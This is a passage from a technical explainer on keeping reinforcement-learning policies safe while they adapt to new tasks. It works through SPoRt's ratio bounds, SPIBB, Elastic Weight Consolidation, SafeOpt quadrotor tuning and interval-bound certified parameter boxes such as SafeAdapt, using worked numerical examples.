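At each time step, a program finds the permitted distribution closest in KL divergence to the new policy's distribution. This is a convex optimisation problem, which a desktop computer solves in milliseconds. If the solver fails, the robot can fall back on the base policy.

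With a = 1.12, the mean of a single control can move by at most about 0.11 standard deviations of the base policy, so a more random base policy can be adapted further. The adapted policy cannot be deployed greedily, because if it always takes the same action in a state, its action distribution has zero width and the ratio is infinite.

### Training with Projected PPO

Engineers may already have a fast policy from a simulator, in which case they only need to project it before using it on the real robot. Otherwise, they can train one with SPoRt's algorithm, Projected PPO:

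1. The program copies the base policy into a new network, the task policy. It also trains a second network to predict the future reward under the base policy.
2. The robot runs the projected version of the task policy, never the task policy itself.
3. The program updates the task policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. It stops pushing an action's probability once it is 20 percent away from its value in the projected policy that collected the data.
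4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The 20 percent rule keeps the task policy from drifting far beyond what the projection permits. The guarantee comes from the projection, which always compares the policy with the original base policy.

The guarantee applies to each training run separately. Training in the paper took 30,000 steps, or roughly 2,100 runs of 14 steps each. With a bound of 0.1, about 210 of those runs could end in a violation without contradicting the theorem.

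### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that must avoid a hazard and reach a goal within a time limit. Entering the hazard or running out of time counts as a violation. They trained a base policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with several violations during training, and then recorded about 10,000 runs of the finished policy. With a 1 in 10 million chance of a wrong claim, these runs gave an e_base of 0.009, which corresponds to about 45 violations among the recorded runs.

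Because the bound grows so quickly with T, the team shortened the runs. It had the robot choose a new action a tenth as often as in the simulator's default setting. It also cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21, since the base policy needed only about 14 on average. A shorter limit makes more runs fail but lowers the exponent in the bound. The team picked 21 because it allowed the largest policy ratio at e_task = 1, where the bound excludes nothing. A different limit might have been better for a stricter target.

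The new task rewarded the robot for reaching the goal quickly, which favors paths close to the hazard. With a ratio limit of 1.12, the guaranteed bound on risk rose elevenfold to 0.1, while the average successful run became only 2.1 percent shorter, falling from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. The bound reached 1 near a limit of 1.25.

The new policies were much safer than the formula could show. Applying the scenario approach to 1,000 test runs at each setting gave bounds of about 0.025 over the whole range from 1 to 1.25. These bounds are above 0.009 largely because there were fewer runs. At the same confidence, even 1,000 runs without a violation would lower the bound only to 0.016.

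Policies trained with Projected PPO stayed near 0.025 even at a ratio limit of 100, where the average run took 12.0 steps. At the same limit, a projected policy that had learned to drive straight at the goal and ignore the hazard was faster, at 11.3 steps, but violated the requirement far more often.

Testing the finished policy gave a bound of 0.025, while the formula gave 0.1 at a ratio limit of 1.12. But testing requires running an untested policy 1,000 times. The formula can help engineers decide whether those first runs are an acceptable risk.

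### Why long runs leave little room for change

If e_base is 0.009 and the engineers accept a bound of 0.1, aᵀ can be at most 0.1/0.009, or about 11.1. The ratio limit is therefore 11.1 to the power 1/T, which is about 1.024 for runs of 100 steps. The table gives the limit for several run lengths and the largest possible shift in the mean of a single control.

| Steps per run | Largest policy ratio | Largest shift of the mean, in standard deviations |
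|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.024 | 0.024 |
| 210 | 1.012 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 0.0024 |

If the robot chose actions at the default rate, the 21-step runs would take 210 steps, and the row for 210 steps shows the result. A robot that acts ten times per second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes, and at that length the guarantee allows almost no adaptation. Cloete and colleagues call this the method's main limitation.

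### Accepting a policy only if the recordings support it

SPoRt's formula has to cover the worst policy within the ratio limit, so engineers can often get a tighter bound by evaluating a single candidate policy on the recorded runs. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that returns a new policy only if it passes such a test, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

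The test uses importance sampling, which multiplies the return of each recorded run by the product of the policy ratios of all the actions in the run. Suppose a candidate for the lake raises the probability of moving left at x from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers the probability of moving down by the same amount. Among 100 runs of the base policy, two ended in a fall to the left and two in a fall to the right. The falls to the left count double, which gives the correct estimate of 6 percent falls without running the candidate.

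The estimate becomes unreliable when the weights vary a lot. Over 21 steps, ratios of 2 multiply to a weight of about two million, so one such run can outweigh all the others. A companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), derives a lower bound on the candidate's expected return. The calculation caps very large values, which can only lower the estimate, and subtracts a margin for noise to keep the bound valid.

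This makes the test cautious. In an experiment with 100,000 repetitions and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the bound was never wrong. Thomas and colleagues also tried a bootstrap, which estimates the noise by resampling the data. Its error rate was close to the permitted 5 percent, so it wasted less data, but for some distributions its error rate can exceed the permitted one.

The algorithm uses a fifth of the runs to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. If it tested two candidates on the same runs with a 5 percent error rate each, the chance of accepting a bad one could reach 10 percent.

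Repeated adaptation causes the same problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) bounded the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k updates by 2δ, where δ is the error rate of one test. Thomas's *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017) corrects this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 updates. Keeping it at 0.05 over 20 updates would require an error rate of 0.0025 per test, and therefore more data.

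Thomas and colleagues also use "safe" in a weaker sense than SPoRt does. They call a policy safe if its expected return is high enough, but a policy with a high expected return can still cause accidents. On the lake, a 20-move route that avoids every risk has a return of about 0.83. A six-move route through x with a 4 percent chance of falling has an expected return of about 0.91, so the test could accept it as a safe improvement. Engineers can avoid this by defining the return as 1 for a run without a violation and 0 otherwise, so that the test bounds the probability of a violation.

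### Keeping the old behaviour where data are scarce

Another approach lets the new policy differ from the base policy only on actions that the data records often enough. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) present such an algorithm, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It counts how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data. If a pair's count is below a threshold, SPIBB copies the action's probability in that state from the base policy. It gives the state's remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best in a model fitted to the data.

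Suppose the recordings include 500 visits to x, with 450 moves down, 30 up, 10 left and 10 right. With a threshold of 20, left and right each keep their probability of 0.02, and SPIBB assigns the remaining 0.96 to down. The agent still falls in 4 percent of runs, because SPIBB copies the base policy's probabilities for rarely tried actions even when those actions are dangerous.

One variant is allowed to lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this variant removes all probability from such an action if it looks worse than the current estimate. At x, the agent would then always go down and never fall. The variant has no safety theorem, but it did better than the version with a theorem in most of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues. A later method, *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija,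 Thomas and colleagues, 2021), adds explicit safety constraints.

SPIBB's theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy's expected return is at most slightly below the base policy's. Laroche and colleagues point out that the data needed for importance sampling grow exponentially with the length of the run, whereas SPIBB's possible loss grows only linearly with the planning horizon. Even so, for a grid of 25 cells with a discount factor of 0.95, limiting the loss to 0.1 with 95 percent confidence would require a threshold in the millions, while the experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

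These low thresholds worked well in practice. On the 25-cell grid, the base policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The team generated data sets and trained new policies 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from recordings improved the average score, but its worst 1 percent of policies were disastrous, sometimes even with large data sets. The base policy took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome could make a bad action look good. SPIBB avoided nearly all of these failures.

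SPIBB requires the base policy's action probabilities, which may be unknown if, for instance, human operators produced the recordings. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates them from the data. Its bound on the sampling error implies that, for the lake's 44 pairs of cell and move, about 6,700 runs are enough to ensure with 95 percent confidence that the recorded visit frequencies differ from the true ones by less than 0.1 in total.

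If the old policy never took a particular action, the policy ratio for that action is infinite and the usual bounds fail. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses this for single-decision problems. Its bounds replace the largest weight, or the average squared weight, with quantities calculated from the data. They cover the whole distribution of outcomes, including the bad tail that an average can hide.

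### Generating the missing scenarios

Recorded runs rarely include the unusual states in which a policy is most likely to fail. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) look for such states and train the policy on them.

The method first trains a policy and records 1,000 runs. It then trains a variational autoencoder on the states the policy encounters. This network compresses each state into a short list of numbers and can generate similar states. Finally, the method draws two boundaries in the compressed space, one around a strict estimate of the safe region and the other around a more generous estimate.

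The states between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". In a second phase, the policy trains on runs that begin in these states, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. Without one, the runs begin in ordinary initial states that led to similar states in the recorded runs.

The tests used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the pole-balancing task CartPole. The table shows lower and upper bounds on the violation probability at 99.9 percent confidence. Adversarial training, a competing method, disturbs the policy's inputs.

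| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Generated scenarios | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

Generated scenarios gave the lowest upper bounds on the failure rate, and additional ordinary training hardly helped. This supports the idea that the choice of training states matters more than their number. But with an upper bound of 0.15, up to about one run in seven could still fail, and the method offers no protection during training.

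The bounds also hold only if training runs represent later use, but the second phase deliberately changes where runs start. Engineers would therefore have to calculate the final bounds from runs with ordinary starting states. The published formula also gives bounds that are slightly too low. For 1,000 clean runs and a boundary with two parameters, it gives 0.005, while the theorem behind it gives 0.009.

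### When the environment changes after the recordings

If a drone picks up a load after its 10,000 test runs, e_base and any bound derived from it no longer apply. The same is true if the lake in the downstream task has holes in different places. The runs then have to come from the new lake, where the old policy may fail so often that e_base is useless as a starting point. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies every day for this reason.

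Laroche and colleagues varied the noise in a simulated helicopter task but kept the old base policy. A neural-network version of SPIBB still improved on that policy in noisier conditions. However, the recordings came from the changed simulator, so the experiment does not test how the method performs with outdated recordings.

Cloete and colleagues extend their theorem to changed conditions. Suppose no starting state becomes more than c times as likely, and no transition more than b times as likely. The bound then becomes

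e_new = e_base · c · (a · b)ᵀ.

With e_base = 0.009, T = 21 and b = 1.05, the bound for an unchanged policy rises to about 0.025. A policy ratio of 1.12 raises it further to 0.27, and if some starting states also become twice as likely, it doubles to 0.54. Changes in the environment therefore leave even less room to change the policy while keeping the bound low.

Many realistic changes have no finite b. Moving down from x never leads into a hole on dry ice but does so with probability 2/3 on slippery ice, so the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. A steady wind causes the same problem for a drone whose movements follow a normal distribution, because it shifts the distribution without narrowing it. Even when b is finite, the engineers have to know it in advance, although the original method needed no knowledge of the dynamics.

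The alternative is to test the base policy again under the new conditions. A bound of 0.01 would again take 1,604 clean runs, and the old guarantee would not apply to them. Cloete and colleagues suggest training a base policy in a simulator or with a safety harness, then validating it in the real environment. A harness would also make sense for the new test runs, but a simulator would first have to reproduce the new conditions.

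## Does staying close to tested parameters keep a policy safe?

Limiting the policy ratio, as SPoRt does, comes with a proof but leaves almost no room for change in long runs. Researchers who study forgetting use a looser restriction on the network's parameters. They let training change the parameters for the new task but pull them back towards the values that worked on the source task. This requires only data from the source task, not a model of the environment or a measure of harm.

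### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting happens because updates for a new task also change parameters that the old task depends on. Training on the old and new tasks together avoids this, but it requires keeping the data from every earlier task.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argue that forgetting is avoidable because a large network has many parameter settings that perform equally well. One that solves the second task is therefore likely to lie near the one that solved the first. Their method, Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), looks for it by minimising

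L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the loss on the new task (low when the return is high), θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as a parameter moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for parameters with higher importance Fᵢ.

The importance is the Fisher information, which for a policy is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ ln π(a|s) / ∂θᵢ)²],

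averaged over the states and actions of the source task. It is large if a small change to the parameter has a strong effect on the action probabilities. The engineers calculate it once, at the end of source training, and can then discard the data.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally preserved more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the shuffled-pixel test and added one with rotated digits. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

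The team then trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. The total score could range from 0, for random play, to 10, for human-level play in every game. The score stayed below 1 without EWC. EWC allowed the network to learn several games, though it did not perform as well as ten separate networks.

### Why the penalty sets no limit

Consider one parameter with an importance of 1 and a penalty strength of 10. If the new task's reward pulls on it with a constant gradient g, it stops where the spring pulls back equally hard, at a distance of

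g / (λ · F)

from its old value. A gradient of 1 moves it by 0.1, and a gradient of 20 moves it by 2. Since nothing in the method limits g, nothing limits the distance either. Anisimov and colleagues make the same objection, and in their Frozen Lake experiment EWC reduced the loss of safety without preventing it.

A larger λ would hold the parameter more tightly, but it would also limit useful changes. With λ = 200, a gradient of 20 moves the parameter by only 0.1, while a gradient of 1 moves it by 0.005. In practice, this can greatly reduce performance on new tasks. In a later experiment with six Atari games, networks trained with EWC scored only about half as much on a new game as a network trained on that game alone.

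Even a hard limit on the distance would not be enough, because nobody has worked out which distance is safe. Suppose the network scores the safe move at 1.00 and the unsafe move at 0.95, and one parameter adds directly to the unsafe move's score. Increasing that parameter by 0.1 raises the score to 1.05, so an agent that always picks the highest-scoring move now takes the unsafe one. If the unsafe move had started at −3.00, an increase of 2 would not have changed the agent's choice.

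The importance values are also averages. Suppose a parameter affects the agent's moves in only one dangerous cell, where its importance is 1, and the source policy visits that cell once in 1,000 steps. The parameter's average importance is 0.001. If the new task often takes the agent there and its loss has a gradient of 1 for that parameter, the parameter can move by 100. A policy that has learned to avoid danger produces little data near it, so EWC may protect its behaviour there least.

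Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related weakness when they added random noise to the parameters of a trained game-playing network. Noise did less damage when they kept it small for parameters with high measured importance, so the measure is informative. But noise that should not have affected the output at all, according to the Fisher information, did just as much damage. They conclude that the method is overconfident about which parameters are unimportant.

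The source-task data include no information about danger, so elastic weight consolidation (EWC) preserves the old policy's frequent behaviour whether or not it is safe.

### Copying behaviour into a second network

Progress & Compress (P&C), by Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), separates learning a new task from preserving old ones. One network, the active column, learns the new task with no constraint on its parameters. It can use features from a second network, the knowledge base, whose parameters stay fixed during this phase. P&C then copies the new behaviour into the knowledge base and uses a form of EWC to protect the behaviour already stored there.

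The copying step is policy distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's action probabilities. If the teacher moves down at x with probability 0.90 and left with probability 0.02, the student is trained to match those probabilities. The loss is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the teacher visits. The student does not receive the rewards or any reason for the teacher's choices.

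Here too, the average loss can be small despite a dangerous error. Suppose the student matches the example policy everywhere except at x, where it moves left with probability 0.52 and down with probability 0.40. The KL divergence at x is about 0.66. If the teacher visits x once in 1,000 steps, this adds only 0.0007 to the average loss, even though the student's most likely move at x is now into a hole. Even a perfect copy would be only as safe as the teacher, and nothing restrains the teacher while it learns.

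P&C also forgets on purpose. Storing a separate penalty for every past task takes more and more memory, so it keeps one running total of the importance values:

new total = γ · old total + importance for the latest task,

where γ is slightly below 1 (and has nothing to do with the discount factor). In an experiment with 50 handwritten alphabets, Schwarz and colleagues used γ = 0.99. When the network reached the fiftieth alphabet, the importance values from the first counted for about 61 percent of their original size. With γ = 0.95, it would have been 8 percent. The penalty also pulls towards the most recent parameters instead of the original ones, so a network can stay close to its predecessor at every update and still drift far from the version that engineers tested.

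A network of fixed size that has to keep learning can reasonably forget some things gradually, but it should not forget a rule against hitting people, which matters as much after the fiftieth task as after the first.

The table gives the networks' average accuracy over all 50 alphabets after one training pass through the sequence and after five. The last column shows how many numbers each method has to store, including importance values.

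| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| P&C | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |
| Progressive Networks | 86.5% | – | 108 million |
| Separate network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

P&C does well for its size, and it learned new Atari games better than EWC did. But these results are all accuracies or game scores. An average accuracy of 83 percent is good for this problem, while avoiding holes only 83 percent of the time would be a poor record. Schwarz and colleagues did not count unsafe actions, and their paper claims no safety guarantee.

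The last two rows suggest that a more reliable way to preserve a tested policy is to stop changing it. Progressive Networks freeze each task's parameters after training and add new ones for the next task. The old policy's safety test remains valid as long as its parameters, its inputs and the environment stay the same. The system must still recognise which task it faces, or it will run the wrong policy. Storage also grows with every task, very quickly for Progressive Networks.

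### Testing one setting at a time

Safe Bayesian optimisation also works with a controller's parameters, but it measures what happens when they change. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Engineers supply one parameter setting that they know to be safe, and the algorithm tries others on the real machine. Before each trial, a Gaussian process predicts the setting's score for a whole run, whereas the Gaussian processes described earlier model the dynamics.

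Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, use a version of SafeOpt that permits a setting only if

μ − β · σ ≥ limit,

where μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation and β is usually 2. The left side is the lower confidence bound.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the starting setting has an exactly measured score of 1.0. The model assumes a typical score size of 1.0 and a length scale of 0.05, with the same kind of kernel as in the earlier examples. For a setting 0.02 away, it predicts 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the lower bound is about 0.15 and the algorithm may try it. At a distance of 0.03, the bound is −0.26, so that setting is ruled out. If the trial at 0.02 gives a score of 0.95, the bound at 0.03 rises to 0.71, and the algorithm may then try that setting too.

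The method narrows the permitted settings to those that might be the best or might reveal new safe settings, then tries the one with the most uncertain score. It can therefore move far from the starting point if measurements support each step, but it may be unable to reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. It requires smoothness assumptions like those in the 2017 work on learned dynamics, but for the score instead of the dynamics. The experiments again replace the required β with 2, which roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole series. With 30 independent trials at a risk of 2.3 percent each, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50 percent. Most trials are further from the safety limit than this calculation assumes, so the real risk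 should be lower, but the theorem does not show by how much.

### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

In the 2015 experiment, the team tuned two numbers in the position controller of a small commercial quadrotor. One sets how strongly the drone reacts to a position error, and the other sets how strongly it damps its own speed. The team had no model of the manufacturer's on-board software. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre within five seconds. A trial counted as unsafe if it scored much worse than the starting controller.

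The algorithm chose from 10,000 parameter combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. None of its 30 trials fell below the limit, and it found a controller with a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable combination, because the model's predictions were most uncertain there.

A performance score is not always a good measure of safety, and SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the quantities that engineers decide to measure. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), the team tuned a different controller and scored it only on how closely the drone followed its target position. This score favoured aggressive settings that amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed. The team then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. With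 both limits in place, the algorithm stopped before it reached the dangerous settings.

The same paper includes a small case of safe adaptation in which keeping the tested parameters would not have kept the drone safe. The drone first learned to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, and the aggressive settings that worked best at that speed became unsafe at higher speeds. The team made speed an input to the Gaussian process, so that results at one speed informed predictions at similar speeds, and raised the speed only as far as the model could identify a safe setting. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, where its tracking error was close to the limit.

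The guarantee holds under new conditions if at least one safe setting is known for each. Otherwise, the algorithm has to stop for expert input. Forgetting is not a problem here because the old measurements stay in the model and the controller can use a different setting for each speed.

### Two parameters or two million

SafeOpt's main limitation is that it scales poorly with the number of parameters. The number of combinations grows exponentially, as it did for the grids of states, so six parameters with 100 values each give a trillion. A suitable kernel is also harder to choose when there are many parameters. The 2016 paper describes the method as mostly applicable to problems with few parameters, and even the small pendulum network from the work on learned dynamics has more than 1,000.

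Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by searching only part of the parameter space at a time. One approach, cited in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), searches along a single line through the space, so each search has only one parameter. A line search takes little computation, but it can miss improvements that require moving in several directions at once.

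Researchers have also continued to work on the guarantee itself. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) builds on studies of how safe these algorithms really are, including a version for cars that relies on a Lipschitz constant. The constant is easier to interpret than the theorem's limit on irregularity, but engineers still have to know it in advance. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews a field whose applications now include room heating and autonomous racing. The heating study tunes a PID controller, a standard industrial design with three main settings. SafeOpt is most practical for problems of this size.

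The comparison of nine methods by Anisimov and colleagues omits this family, which makes SafeAdapt look like the only proven method that acts on parameters. SafeOpt would also have "Yes" under formal guarantee and "Parameters" under space. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the settings it tries under the current conditions, and the method is practical only for a handful of parameters. SafeOpt does not contradict SafeAdapt's narrower claim to be the first to certify a neural network's safety on an old task during later training.

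## Can a whole region of parameters be proved safe?

One way to prove a whole region of parameters safe is to calculate what the network could output for every setting in it. If none of these settings leads to an unsafe choice, training can move freely inside the region without engineers testing each update. The calculation uses interval bound propagation, which replaces single numbers with ranges and works out how the ranges change from layer to layer. By contrast, Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) keeps parameters near their tested values without establishing which distance is safe, and SafeOpt finds safe settings only by trying them one at a time.

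### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a network scores a safe and an unsafe action in a single state, whose input is the number 1. The network has three weights, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 1. Its hidden value is h = max(0, w₁), the safe action's score is w₂ · h, and the unsafe action's score is w₃ · h. The scores are 2 and 1, so a greedy agent picks the safe action.

If every weight can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the possible weights form a box in parameter space. Since w₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so does h. The safe score is then at least 1.9 · 0.9 = 1.71, and the unsafe score is at most 1.1 · 1.1 = 1.21. This proves that all of the infinitely many networks in the box pick the safe action.

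If the weights can vary by 0.3, the interval calculation gives a minimum safe score of 1.7 · 0.7 = 1.19 and a maximum unsafe score of 1.3 · 1.3 = 1.69, so the proof fails. Every network in this larger box is still safe, because both scores use the same h, and w₂ is at least 1.7 while w₃ is at most 1.3. The proof fails because the calculation uses h = 0.7 for the safe score and h = 1.3 for the unsafe one. It can prove safety only for variations below 0.2, although all the networks are safe for variations below 0.5.

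Such errors are always on the cautious side, but they build up as the ranges pass through more layers. *BARRIER* (2026), which uses interval arithmetic to erase information from networks, calls this the wrapping effect and avoids it by constraining each layer separately.

The weights can have different ranges. If w₁ varies by only 0.11, the proof still works when w₂ and w₃ vary by 0.33, and the box has about 50 percent more volume than one with 0.2 for all three. Because w₁ affects both scores, narrowing its range tightens both bounds. A search for the largest box therefore tends to give weights in early layers narrower ranges than those in late layers.

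### From nested boxes to the largest box

Such boxes have been used against forgetting since at least 2022, when Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues published *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. Their example is an autonomous car that learned to drive in winter and must still be able to handle snow after a summer of further training. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, assigns each task a box inside the boxes of all earlier tasks.

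Boxes are practical because their overlap is easy to calculate. If the first task allows a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second allows 0.9 to 1.4, both allow 0.9 to 1.2. For regions of arbitrary shape, finding the overlap is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. Each new task can only shrink the allowed region, but the first task's box still applies however many tasks follow. The penalty in Progress & Compress, by contrast, lets the network drift a little further with every update.

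InterContiNet starts with a large box and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy is high enough. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, object that this finds some valid box but not a large one, and that the box can collapse to almost nothing. They search for the largest region instead. They call a connected region T around the current parameters a locally invariant domain if every θ′ in T satisfies

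E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ,

where φ measures bad performance on an example x with correct answer y, and δ is the permitted average. In their experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy. The current parameters alone form a valid domain if they meet the limit, but a region with one point allows no learning.

No practical method can search through regions of every possible shape, so the algorithm considers only simple ones, mainly boxes. It looks for the box that maximises

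size + λ · (δ − worst-case φ in the box),

using interval bounds for the worst case. The weight λ rises while the bound exceeds δ, which makes the box shrink, and falls when there is room to spare. Since accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute based on the probability of the correct answer. A final calculation then checks the finished box against the real accuracy requirement. Each bound takes at most about four times as long to compute as the network's ordinary output.

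Once the box is computed, engineers can use any training algorithm and any new data. If an update moves a weight to 1.3 and the box ends at 1.1, the program sets the weight to 1.1. The weight stops at the same edge whether the gradient is 1 or 20, whereas under EWC's penalty a gradient of 20 moves it twenty times as far as a gradient of 1.

The guarantee covers all data from the old task, but the program can check only a sample of N examples. For a measure between 0 and 1, the result on the sample has to beat the requirement by

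√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the permitted chance of a wrong claim. With β = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, this margin is about 0.039, so guaranteeing 90 percent accuracy takes a worst-case result of 93.9 percent on the sample. With 10,000 examples, 91.2 percent is enough. The margin is valid only if nobody used the same examples to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples in their text, but their pseudocode uses a single data set to train the network and compute the box.

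### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first divided the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In the hardest version, the network had to distinguish all the digits it had learned so far without being told which task an image belonged to. Across 100 runs, the method was competitive with EWC and other methods that protect against forgetting, and it also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. InterContiNet's boxes were prone to collapse. Keeping 15,000 old examples and recomputing the boxes from them improved accuracy considerably in the harder versions.

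A second test used photographs of animals and vehicles. A larger network was trained on the first task, and only its final part was changed afterwards. The method again matched the others in most settings. In one of them, its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the unguaranteed methods achieved. This is normal, because the guarantee has to cover the worst network in the box, and training rarely ends there.

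The team also classified hate speech with several language models. The models stayed fixed and turned each text into a list of numbers, and the team trained and certified a single layer on top. After training on one collection of comments, the layer was adapted to five others while keeping a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the first. Accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than without the box. Results were similar when the team adapted an English sentiment classifier to other languages. These tests avoid the main weakness of interval bounds. With one layer and a fixed input, no weight affects more than one score, so the bounds for each text are exact.

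A large box can leave little room to learn the second task. Among the boxes the search produced, those that allowed the best learning of that task came early, and later ones were larger but worse. The search had gained volume by widening the ranges of weights with little influence and freezing other weights that the second task needed. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search and stops the search before it converges.

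Information about the next task helped much more. In the hardest version of the digit test, an ordinary box allowed an average accuracy of only 0.20 on the second task. With a few examples from that task, the team could freeze the 82.5 percent of weights that mattered least for it and search over only the rest, which raised the average to 0.73. Without such examples, the best result from freezing weights was 0.39, and results varied widely between runs. The ability to learn the new task evidently depends on this information, though safety on the old task does not.

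On two digit tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for unprotected training and 70 for InterContiNet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to computing the box, but that step took 13 seconds, slightly less than half of the 27 seconds added to unprotected training.

### How SafeAdapt builds its box

Unlike an image classifier, a reinforcement learning policy influences which inputs it encounters, which complicates applying this framework. An adapted policy can reach states that are missing from any recording of the old one. Anisimov and colleagues solve this in SafeAdapt by checking every state where a wrong move is possible, whether or not the policy visits it. Because they list all these states instead of sampling them, they need no margin for sampling error.

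The list comes from the unsafety labelling function,

U(s,a) = 1 if P(next state is unsafe | s, a) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

On the dry frozen lake, U marks nine of the 44 cell-move pairs as unsafe. Two are at x, the cell with a hole on each side, and the other seven safety-critical cells have one each. A short rule such as "a move into an adjacent hole is unsafe" generates all of these labels, so nobody has to enter them by hand.

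SafeAdapt then works as follows:

1. It lists all safety-critical states and the safe actions in each.
2. It checks that the source policy is safe in every one of them, and stops if it is not.
3. It searches for the largest box around the source parameters in which interval bounds prove every policy safe.
4. It trains on the downstream task with an ordinary algorithm and clips the parameters into the box after each update.

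In the second step, the certificate requires a safe choice even in cells the policy never visits, where ordinary training gives it little reason to behave well. In the experiments, Anisimov's team therefore trained each source policy further on the labels until it preferred a safe action in every critical state.

The box in the third step extends equally far on both sides of each source value, and the search maximises the sum of the logarithms of its half-widths. This symmetry can exclude safe parameter values. In the tiny network, raising w₂ only increases the safe action's score, so w₂ needs no upper limit, but a symmetric box imposes one. The original framework lets the two sides differ.

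### The threshold M/(1 + M)

A greedy agent is safe in a state if its most probable action is safe. This test gives only a yes or no, which a gradient-based search cannot use, so SafeAdapt adds up the probabilities of all the safe actions. In a state with M safe actions, it requires

total safe probability > M / (1 + M).

If the total probability of the M safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M), their average probability exceeds 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most probable. A lower threshold would not always work, because with a total of exactly M/(1 + M), each safe action could have probability 1/(1 + M) and tie with a single unsafe one.

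At x, two moves are safe, so the threshold is 2/3. A policy that moves up and down with probability 0.35 each gives the safe moves a total probability of 0.70 and passes. But SafeAdapt uses one threshold for the whole lake, based on the largest M in any safety-critical state. The other seven critical cells have three safe moves, so the threshold rises to 0.75 and the same policy fails at x. The proof also works with a separate threshold for each state, which would let the policy pass at x.

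A policy can also be safe without meeting even its own state's threshold. Suppose the two safe moves at x have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 and the two unsafe moves have 0.2 each. A greedy agent takes the first safe move, although the safe moves total only 0.6. If the safe moves have 0.3 each and one unsafe move has 0.4, the total is still 0.6, but the agent falls into a hole. When the total at x is between 1/3 and 2/3, it does not determine whether the policy is safe.

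Anisimov and colleagues state that low values are inconclusive and prove it in their appendix. However, according to part 4 of their Proposition 1, as printed, any total at or below the threshold means the policy is unsafe. The first example above contradicts this. The mistake does not affect their safety theorem, which uses only part 3, the argument for totals above the threshold.

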